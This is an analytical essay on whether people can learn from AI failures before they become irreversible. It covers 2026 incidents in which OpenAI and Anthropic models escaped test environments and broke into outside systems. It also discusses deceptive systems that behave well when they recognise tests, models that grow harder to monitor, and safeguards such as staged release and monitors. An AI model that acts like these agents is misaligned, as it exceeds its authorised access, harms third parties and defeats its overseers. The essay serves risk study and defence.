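The new rules had their first major test in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet.

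Because the harm was limited, the companies could study what had happened, but they were much less successful at noticing it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, wrote to Anthropic that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents unaided.

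The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its tests after they finished.

People at OpenAI noticed a problem earlier, but the warning was not passed on. In late May, one team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

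The public learned of the incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, which covers a limited set of incidents outside tests.

OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour, but under terms that an aviation investigator would not have to accept from an airline. It limited them to 18 days of activity, beginning a month after the first warning signs, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

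Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July, it described the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no single root cause. It has since agreed to an investigation by METR with wider access to records and staff.

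OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests and training, isolated their test environments more strictly and added live monitoring. At OpenAI, staff who receive the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, the model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation.

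The lesson spread from one developer to another, since Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also reports that it asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt common practices. These include checking that a test is isolated before it begins, but other developers can ignore this advice.

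Regulators moved more slowly. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open formal investigations in December or January. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests.

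California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting recommendations, published in November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

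*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but says California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

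## Where learning afterwards fails for high-stakes AI

A safety law passed after one failure can help prevent the next, but only if people can recover from the first. Some people fear that advanced AI could cause an unrecoverable failure. They also doubt that people could learn from AI's failures in time, because AI may improve faster than anyone can correct it, its failures may look like successes, and it may do harm so gradually that no accident ever prompts an inquiry.

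### Failures that nobody can undo

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorts risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. A stolen car is a personal loss and a worldwide recession is a global one, but people can recover from both. An *existential risk* threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to limit its future permanently and drastically.

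Bostrom argues that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". Societies learned to deal with epidemics, earthquakes and dangerous animals because these struck repeatedly and always left survivors. He adds that people may not fear an existential disaster as much as they should, since nobody has ever seen one.

Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists had to settle the question by calculation, because if the fear had been justified, nobody would have survived the test to learn from it. Such a fire turned out to be physically impossible. The case supports thinking ahead, but it also shows that a catastrophe can seem possible when it isn't.

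Some critics accept this reasoning about final disasters but doubt that AI would cause one. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argues that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. The survivors could then learn from it, but the harm would be too great to justify waiting for such a failure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the objection more precise by listing the steps required. Hazardous behaviour by an AI would have to cause serious effects in the real world. Those effects would have to spread widely, and people would have to fail to stop them before they led to a catastrophe for civilisation. People would then have to fail to preserve or rebuild enough to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others.

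If each of the five steps had an even chance of following the one before, about one hazardous episode in 32 would end in permanent disaster. But a single cause can weaken several safeguards at once. If people rely on the same AI model to detect trouble, stop it and repair the damage, a flaw in that model makes every later step more likely. If each step had a 90% chance, 59% of episodes would end in permanent disaster. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so listing the steps is not enough to settle the dispute.

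### What it is worth to wait

Economists have studied a similar problem in nature conservation. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people may do better to delay an irreversible project even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. A town can still build on a wetland after leaving it alone for ten years, but it cannot easily restore a drained wetland after learning that the wetland had kept the river from flooding.

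*Quasi-option value* is economists' term for the value of what people learn by delaying such a decision. According to the OECD, it depends on three conditions: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and people can learn more before they decide.

Suppose a company can release an AI system with an 80% chance of a gain of 30 and a 20% chance of a loss of 100. On average, releasing it is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4.

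Waiting costs 5. If the company learns by waiting whether the system is dangerous, it will release the system only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 19. If the company learns nothing, it faces the same choice as before but has lost 5, so waiting is worth 4 − 5 = −1.

If people can undo a failure for 10, the company loses 10 instead of 100. Going ahead is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22, which is more than even the most informative wait is worth.

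| | Failure costs 100 and is permanent | People can undo a failure for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 4 | 22 |
| Wait and find out whether the system is dangerous | 19 | 19 |
| Wait and learn nothing | −1 | 17 |

Bostrom and Hanson could both accept this arithmetic. Bostrom is concerned with failures in the first column, while Hanson expects most AI failures to be in the second. Hanson also expects people to learn little during a pause, so the two could disagree about what waiting would teach. If the permanent loss is 100, waiting is better than going ahead only if it has more than a 25% chance of revealing the danger.

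If the permanent loss were 1,000, releasing the system would be worth −176, so the company should not release it without knowing more. Even with a loss this large, waiting would be better than abandoning the system at once only if it had more than about a 21% chance of producing an answer. A limited release may teach the company more than a pause, but it is acceptable only if a failure in the trial would be bearable.

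People who favour a pause also have to decide when it should happen. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for safety research with a later one of the same length. An early pause protects people during more of AI's development. A later one lets researchers study stronger models, which may teach them more, and leaves less time for their findings to go out of date. But waiting exposes people to dangers that earlier research might have removed, and the later pause may itself be more hazardous.

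In this model, a later pause is better than an early one only if stronger AI systems make the research more productive and early findings would have lost some of their value. The comparison leaves out some complications, such as safety research that also makes AI more capable.

Competition can keep developers from delaying a release even when everyone would benefit from the delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that if a catastrophe would hurt all competitors equally, its severity has no effect on when they release their systems.

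Suppose two companies are racing to release an AI system. The first to release gains 30 and the second gains 10, but the race brings a 20% chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 100, whichever of them causes it. If a company expects its rival to go ahead anyway, its expected payoff is 30 − 20 = 10 if it is first and 10 − 20 = −10 if it is second, a difference of 20. If each company would lose 1,000 in the disaster, the payoffs fall to −170 and −190, but the difference is still 20.

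The result depends on the companies sharing the loss equally. A company would have some reason to wait if it had to pay more for a disaster it caused than for one its rival caused. Liability law is meant to create that incentive.

### Does AI progress come in jumps?

People may also lose the chance to correct a failure because AI changes too quickly. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* summarises an extreme case described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI. In this case, computers stay weak and improve slowly until a single system suddenly gains very powerful general abilities and overwhelms every other power on Earth. Experience with the weaker systems would have done little to prepare anyone for it.

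Hanson replies that AI progress is unlikely to be so *lumpy*, his term for progress that comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Single inventions often bring sudden change, but the jumps average out across a broad field. If a field has 100 equally important tasks and an invention doubles performance on one, average performance rises by only 1%. Hanson considers mental work an even broader field than energy or transport, so a breakthrough that transformed all of it would have to be exceptionally large.

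The averaging fails if one method improves every task at once, much as backup generators fail together when they share a fuel supply. An invention that doubled performance on all 100 tasks would double the average. This has become more plausible since Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in 2008, because a single new language model can outperform the last one at programming, law and medicine.

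Yudkowsky takes some of his evidence from evolution. The human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans can do vastly more. He attributes this largely to better mental algorithms. A few improvements to an AI's design might produce a similar leap in ability.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead credits culture, through which people accumulate knowledge and pass it on. If he is right, a brilliant mind achieves little alone, which seems to favour Hanson. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they do not have to build up that knowledge themselves.

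### How fast AI is improving

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked for signs of a jump towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Companies had greatly expanded their training of AI, and he had seen reasonable arguments that progress would become very fast. By August 2025, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but had made no very large jumps.

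Greenblatt used a measure called the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates time horizons mostly from software tasks. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

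| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth over 18 months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 6-fold |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 8-fold |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | About 3.6 months | 32-fold |

These figures support Hanson's view that progress comes in steps, but the steps can still come too fast for people to learn from failures. Suppose regulators take 18 months to investigate a failure, agree on a rule and enforce it. At the latest rate, the time horizon doubles five times in that period. A rule designed for systems that can handle one-hour tasks would take effect when systems could handle 32-hour tasks. Regulators took 20 months to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, but the aircraft was not becoming more capable in the meantime.

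An AI with a time horizon 32 times longer is not 32 times more capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

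Test results may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation suggested that the best models could complete tasks of nearly 27 hours with 80% success at the start of September 2026, while OpenAI's data on its own work implied about 12 minutes. The gap had grown since June.

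Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes training easier. Progress in other work may be slower. This is only partly reassuring, because finding and exploiting software flaws is also programming, and such flaws can affect many organisations at once.

Small steps could still add up to something like Yudkowsky's jump if AI speeds up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no clear bottleneck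 ahead.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two questions that the findings raise. The first is how soon AI will be able to do all AI research, which he now expects to happen earlier than he did before. The second is whether progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. Suppose an improvement of 10 points lets AI researchers find another 8, which lets them find 6.4, and so on, so that the gains shrink and add up to 50 points. If the first 10 points led to 12 and the same ratio held, each gain would be larger than the last.

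Nobody yet knows which case applies. Davidson moderately raised his estimate of the chance of such an explosion, but he calls it "far from inevitable" because research may soon run short of computing power for experiments. Learning afterwards depends on how much AI changes between a failure and its correction, so it could still work during rapid progress if corrections sped up too. AI could help people investigate and repair failures faster.

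### Failures that look like success

People learn nothing from a failure, even one they could easily undo, if they mistake it for a success. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes two ways this could happen. In the first, AI becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure, but what they want is harder to measure.

Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and its residents report 800. The police start using an AI system to reduce reported crime, and it does so partly by making crimes tedious to report. The next year there are 1,100 crimes, but residents report only 660. Reported crime has fallen by 17.5%, although actual crime has risen by 10%. The town might reward the system's makers and recommend the system to neighbouring towns.

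Christiano fears that the same thing could happen across society. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a civilisation that pursues economic growth and neglects human values that growth figures don't measure. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its designers intended.

People have dealt with milder versions of this problem. Many governments survey the public about crime because police records miss much of it. The town could discover its mistake in the same way, as long as AI cannot also influence the survey and someone has thought of the right question to ask.

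The second kind of failure is harder to detect. Training rewards a system for good results, whatever its reasons for producing them. If a system aims to gain influence, good behaviour may be the best way to get it, at least while people are in charge. The system would then pass the same tests as one that aims to help.

People learn much less from testing a system if it can recognise tests. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and a deceptive system misbehaves in 1% of the tests it mistakes for real use. If it never recognises a test, 1,000 tests without misbehaviour lower the probability that it is deceptive from 10% to about 5 in a million. If it recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the same results lower the probability only to about 9%.

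In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. This weakens the argument that people will notice a problem while it is still small, though it does not establish that the models have hidden aims.

Christiano thinks the danger would be greatest once society depended so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then start the cascade of malfunctions he describes. People would be trying to regain control when they most needed the systems to work.

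Hanson doubts that AI systems would act together against people. He expects different companies' systems to compete, and people to have their own AI advisers. In *Linkpost*, a forum discussion of his essay from 2022, a critic answers that rival AI systems might still have more in common with each other than with people, and might even be copies of the same model. The critic compares people to horses, which never coordinated well enough to resist being put to work. Hanson replies that horses did not build humans, or raise them in a horse society to serve particular horses.

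His reply is a reason to doubt a conspiracy, but systems can also fail together without conspiring, as the AI agents did when they crowded onto the same server. Competition between companies does little to protect against such failures if their models respond to a crisis in the same way.

### Harm without an accident

Investigators usually start from an event, such as a crash or an outage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any such event. It would be enough for people to keep replacing human workers and decision-makers with AI that does the job better, even if AI never improved suddenly or plotted to take power.

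Economies and governments now serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. People also influence them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence would weaken if AI did most of the work. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

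Ordinary statistics could hide workers' loss of economic influence. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, but workers' share falls to 10%. They now receive 100, so they are richer, and growth looks excellent. But they control a much smaller part of the economy, and companies have less reason to care what they want.

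Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In the worst case, which they call *absolute disempowerment*, AI companies would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford necessities. People might notice long before then, but problems in one area of society could make those in another harder to correct. Companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence voters and governments, which would then be less likely to restrict them.

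Competition also discourages anyone from stopping alone. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and students may avoid professions that AI seems likely to take over. CeSIA points out that there is no clear line between helpful AI and dangerous dependence. By the time people want to reverse that dependence, it could be as hard as running a modern economy without computers.

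The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, in which many lesser harms accumulate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that her scenario combines manipulation, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. None of these has to be catastrophic alone, but together they weaken society's resilience until a chain of events leads to an irreversible collapse.

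Each of these harms might use up some of the slack that keeps cascades small. People could then fix every individual fault without noticing that the whole system had become more fragile.

Jedlička objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that would slow the process down. He argues that society has rarely slid into catastrophe without serious opposition, as it does in these scenarios. People who expected to lose their jobs or their freedom would organise, and governments might respond. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the AI arrived.

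If Jedlička is right, expectations alone may make people act before any accident happens, but a strong reaction may be misdirected. He compares the possible effects of such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

Hanson regards the fear of gradual drift as a fear of change in general. People have expressed similar worries about immigration, social media and young people who question tradition, so he thinks anyone with this fear should try to slow all large changes rather than focus on AI. He also notes that companies and governments have long been far more capable than any individual, yet people do not seem much worse off for it.

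Kulveit and colleagues have an answer to that comparison, which is that companies and governments have always needed people to work for them. The critic in *Linkpost* makes a similar point with an imaginary island, Atlantis. European traders arrive in 1500, and the islanders welcome Europeans as servants and craftsmen, but Atlantean law forbids the islanders to understand European technology. By 1800, Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Each step was gradual and voluntary, yet the critic thinks the Atlanteans would have been foolish to expect to stay in charge.

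The story assumes that the islanders can't keep up, as people might be unable to keep up with AI, and that they never change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that handing over decisions becomes an existential problem only if people permanently lose any realistic way to take them back. A government that still has trained staff, working alternatives and the power to cancel contracts could reverse a bad decision even after years of delegation. Gradual change would then leave more time for learning than a sudden disaster, as long as someone keeps checking that those options still exist.

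### Would small failures give warning?

Hanson's case for waiting is strongest if small AI failures reliably come before large ones and share a cause with them, and if people notice the small failures and act in time.

Suppose a flaw in AI systems causes a small failure once a year on average and an irreversible one once every ten years. Both occur at random. People begin to correct the flaw only after a small failure, and the correction always works.

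| How people respond | Chance that the irreversible failure comes first |
|---|---|
| They correct the flaw immediately after the first small failure | 9% |
| They take 3 months | 11% |
| They take 18 months | 22% |
| They take 18 months and notice only half of the small failures | 28% |
| They take 18 months and begin only after the third small failure | 35% |

A quick response reduces the danger considerably, but even an immediate one leaves a 9% chance of disaster, because the irreversible failure may happen before any small one. That risk would be acceptable for many ordinary failures but much too high for one that ended civilisation. The example also assumes that the risk stays the same, but if AI became more powerful every few months, the danger could grow while people were still working on the correction.

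Deceptive systems would make the warnings less reliable. A deceptive system that waited to misbehave until it could succeed might have a better safety record in its first years of use than an honest but clumsy one.

But earlier, weaker systems might attempt deception badly, and people could then study their mistakes. If each generation of AI is only a little more capable than the last, people may see several clumsy attempts before a successful one, but they may see no failed attempts if the abilities needed to deceive people and to escape their control arrive together.

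Small failures can still reveal which safeguards are weak. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could escape from a test and that the people in charge could miss the signs. It did not show whether society could recover if such agents took over essential services. People would have to study recovery separately, for example by practising how to run a hospital or a power grid without AI.

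People may also fail to act on a clear warning. Bostrom points out that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

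## Keeping failures small enough to learn from

People who cannot prevent every failure can still take precautions that keep failures local, visible and reversible. If a failure is local, most people escape it and can learn from it. If it is visible, someone will investigate, and if it is reversible, people get another attempt. These precautions require less foresight than prevention does, because people need to know how far a failure could spread and how to stop it, but not what will cause it.

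Thapa and colleagues describe an approach for AI in critical infrastructure that they call *bounded deployment*. The operator gives the AI narrow permissions, isolates it from other systems, keeps a way to undo its actions and requires a person to approve the important ones.

### Separating networks

Cutting every link between two parts of a network confines a cascade to the part where it began, even if R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is above 1 there.

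On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Protective devices disconnected the power lines to France, and the blackout hardly spread beyond the border. Operators then reconnected lines from France and Morocco to help restart the grid, and almost everyone had power again by the next morning. The links were useful because they could be disconnected during the collapse and reconnected afterwards.

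Permanent separation can make a failure worse. Texas runs its own grid, with only small links to its neighbours. When extreme cold disabled power plants in February 2021, operators had to cut as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, but the links could bring in only about 1,200. Grids to the north and east also ran short of power, but they could import far more and their cuts were much briefer.

### Automatic halts

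A halt loosens the coupling between systems by adding time between one failure and the next. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall in futures prices.

But a halt that investors can see coming may cause a rush to sell. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if prices fell by 5% and ended it for the day if they fell by 7%. On 7 January, prices reached the 5% limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, investors apparently hurried to sell before the second halt, and prices reached the 7% limit in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading.

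Halting a system also requires a state in which it can stop safely. A stock exchange can close for the day, and an aircraft at the gate can stay there, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

### Varied suppliers and manual fallback

Using different suppliers reduces the share of failures that have a common cause, though usually by less than people hope. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program was run on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so separate teams can make mistakes in the same places.

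Manual fallback instead lowers R. The automated system still fails, but the people who depend on it can carry on. In December 2015, attackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A company that had removed its hand-operated switches, or dismissed the crews who knew how to use them, could not have restored power this way.

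### Breaking things on purpose

Operators of very reliable systems get little practice at handling failures. *Fault injection* gives them practice by deliberately causing small failures while staff are ready to deal with them. Netflix, for example, runs a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off some of the company's servers at random during working hours.

In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of its cloud machines to repair a security flaw. The restarts affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of them did not come back online, but Netflix reported no downtime. It had already designed its service to survive the loss of individual servers.

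Engineers can inject only the faults they think of. In October 2021, a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and took its services offline for about six hours. Earlier drills helped staff bring the services back without overloading them, but no drill had simulated losing the whole network that connected the data centres.

Some tests are too dangerous to run on a working system. The Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of whether the plant could power its pumps in a blackout.

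### Releasing a system in stages

A staged release gives a new system to a few users first, which keeps early failures local. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 uses has about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that appears at random once in 1,000 uses.

The table below compares a full release with a staged one for a system used a million times a day. In the staged release, the company allows 3,000 uses on the first day, 30,000 on the second and 300,000 on the third, then opens the system to everyone. In both cases, it withdraws the system at the end of the first day on which a failure occurs.

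| The fault appears once in | Chance that the first 3,000 uses reveal it | Average failures if everyone starts at once | Average failures in a staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 95% | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 uses | 26% | 100 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 uses | 3% | 10 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 uses | 0.3% | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The first trial misses most of the rarer faults, but later stages catch many of them before everyone is exposed. The rarest fault usually appears only after the full release, so the stages make little difference to it.

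The calculation does not hold for a fault that depends on how many people use the system. If the servers can handle only 500,000 uses a day, all three trial stages go well, and the system fails for everyone on the fourth day. Engineers can look for such a fault with simulated users, provided they simulate the right behaviour. A trial with one AI agent, for example, would not have revealed that nine agents would crowd onto the same server.

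It also matters whether the trial sites resemble the rest. The air traffic devices had passed their tests before one of them exposed the flaw in the network.

A company also needs a way to undo changes. Google engineers estimated in a 2016 book that changes to a running system caused about 70% of outages. Returning to the previous version, known as *rollback*, can end many of these outages before anyone understands the cause, so people can investigate without the pressure of an emergency.

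However, rollback has to work while the system is failing. In the CrowdStrike outage, many computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Restoring a hospital's earlier software also does not undo the effects of a drug already given to a patient.

### What financial regulators require

A *stress test* estimates how an institution would cope with a hypothetical severe event. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest US bank holding companies against a deeper recession and found that ten needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. Regulators could then require those banks to add capital before such losses occurred.

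In 2024, the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack, rather than whether they could prevent one. It asked them to assume that an attack had already damaged the databases of their main systems, and 28 of them also had to carry out an actual recovery test. The central bank found that the banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them.

Testing banks one at a time can miss a supplier they all share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. According to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*, supervisors collected these registers in April and May 2025 and used them to identify the suppliers whose failure would matter most.

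ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the designations on 18 November 2025, less than a month after Amazon's large cloud outage. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* notes that the 19 companies on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

Direct supervision was due to start in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two for each company on the list. Financial firms are still responsible for managing their own dependence on these suppliers.

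The registers make a shared dependency visible, but they don't remove it. DORA also requires firms to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. If 200 banks planned to move from one cloud company to the same competitor, each plan might look sound on its own, but the competitor might not have the capacity to take them all at once. A supervisor would notice this only by comparing the plans.

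### Gradual deployment of AI

OpenAI defends a form of staged release that it calls *iterative deployment*. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence. People would then have had to practice for the dangerous system by treating weak ones with exaggerated caution, and OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks people learn from each release how to make the next system safe.

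The argument depends on each system resembling the next. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only the tools the model had developed.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A staged release does not settle who has the burden of proof, because someone still has to decide what result would stop the next stage.

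OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal deployment that the company paused. The model, which could work alone for very long periods, sometimes got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. After pausing access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

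OpenAI's account, published on 20 July 2026, is a good example of learning from failures that people had kept small, although it comes from the company itself. The next day, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. That failure happened during a test, so limiting the number of users could not have prevented it. Developers also have to contain their tests, because a capable AI agent can do harm before it is released.

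### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

Developers can take some precautions before a model exists. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model.

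Anthropic delayed training for at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

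Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI. It calls this an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates, all highly uncertain. The figures for the waits assume that companies maintain those waits throughout a period of very rapid progress.

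| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
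| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low, but six weeks without pretraining gains far less than six weeks because other research continues. The waits also gain less time than they otherwise would, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two.

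Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is only partly right. A control rod lowers R by absorbing neutrons, so that each split atom causes fewer others to split. A waiting period spaces AI generations further apart without changing how much each one contributes to the next.

Days of delay also don't fully measure what Anthropic gains. If someone steals a model's weights, the company can't get every copy back, so six weeks spent protecting the weights could prevent an irreversible failure even if the pause hardly slows AI progress. How much the pause helps depends on what Anthropic fixes, which outsiders can't easily check. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have paused anyway.

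Two weeks may also be too short to reveal some problems. A fault that appears at random once in 1,000 hours of work should appear within a day or so if testers run 100 copies of the model. But a fault that takes a month of continuous work to develop won't appear in 14 days, however many copies they run. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more capable models to have more problems that short tests can miss, including problems with memory and with large groups of agents, and suggests lengthening the wait over time.

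Some critics want a much greater slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where braking slightly is not enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because he thinks getting risk very low would require many years of slower progress. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

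### Why people may not pay for it

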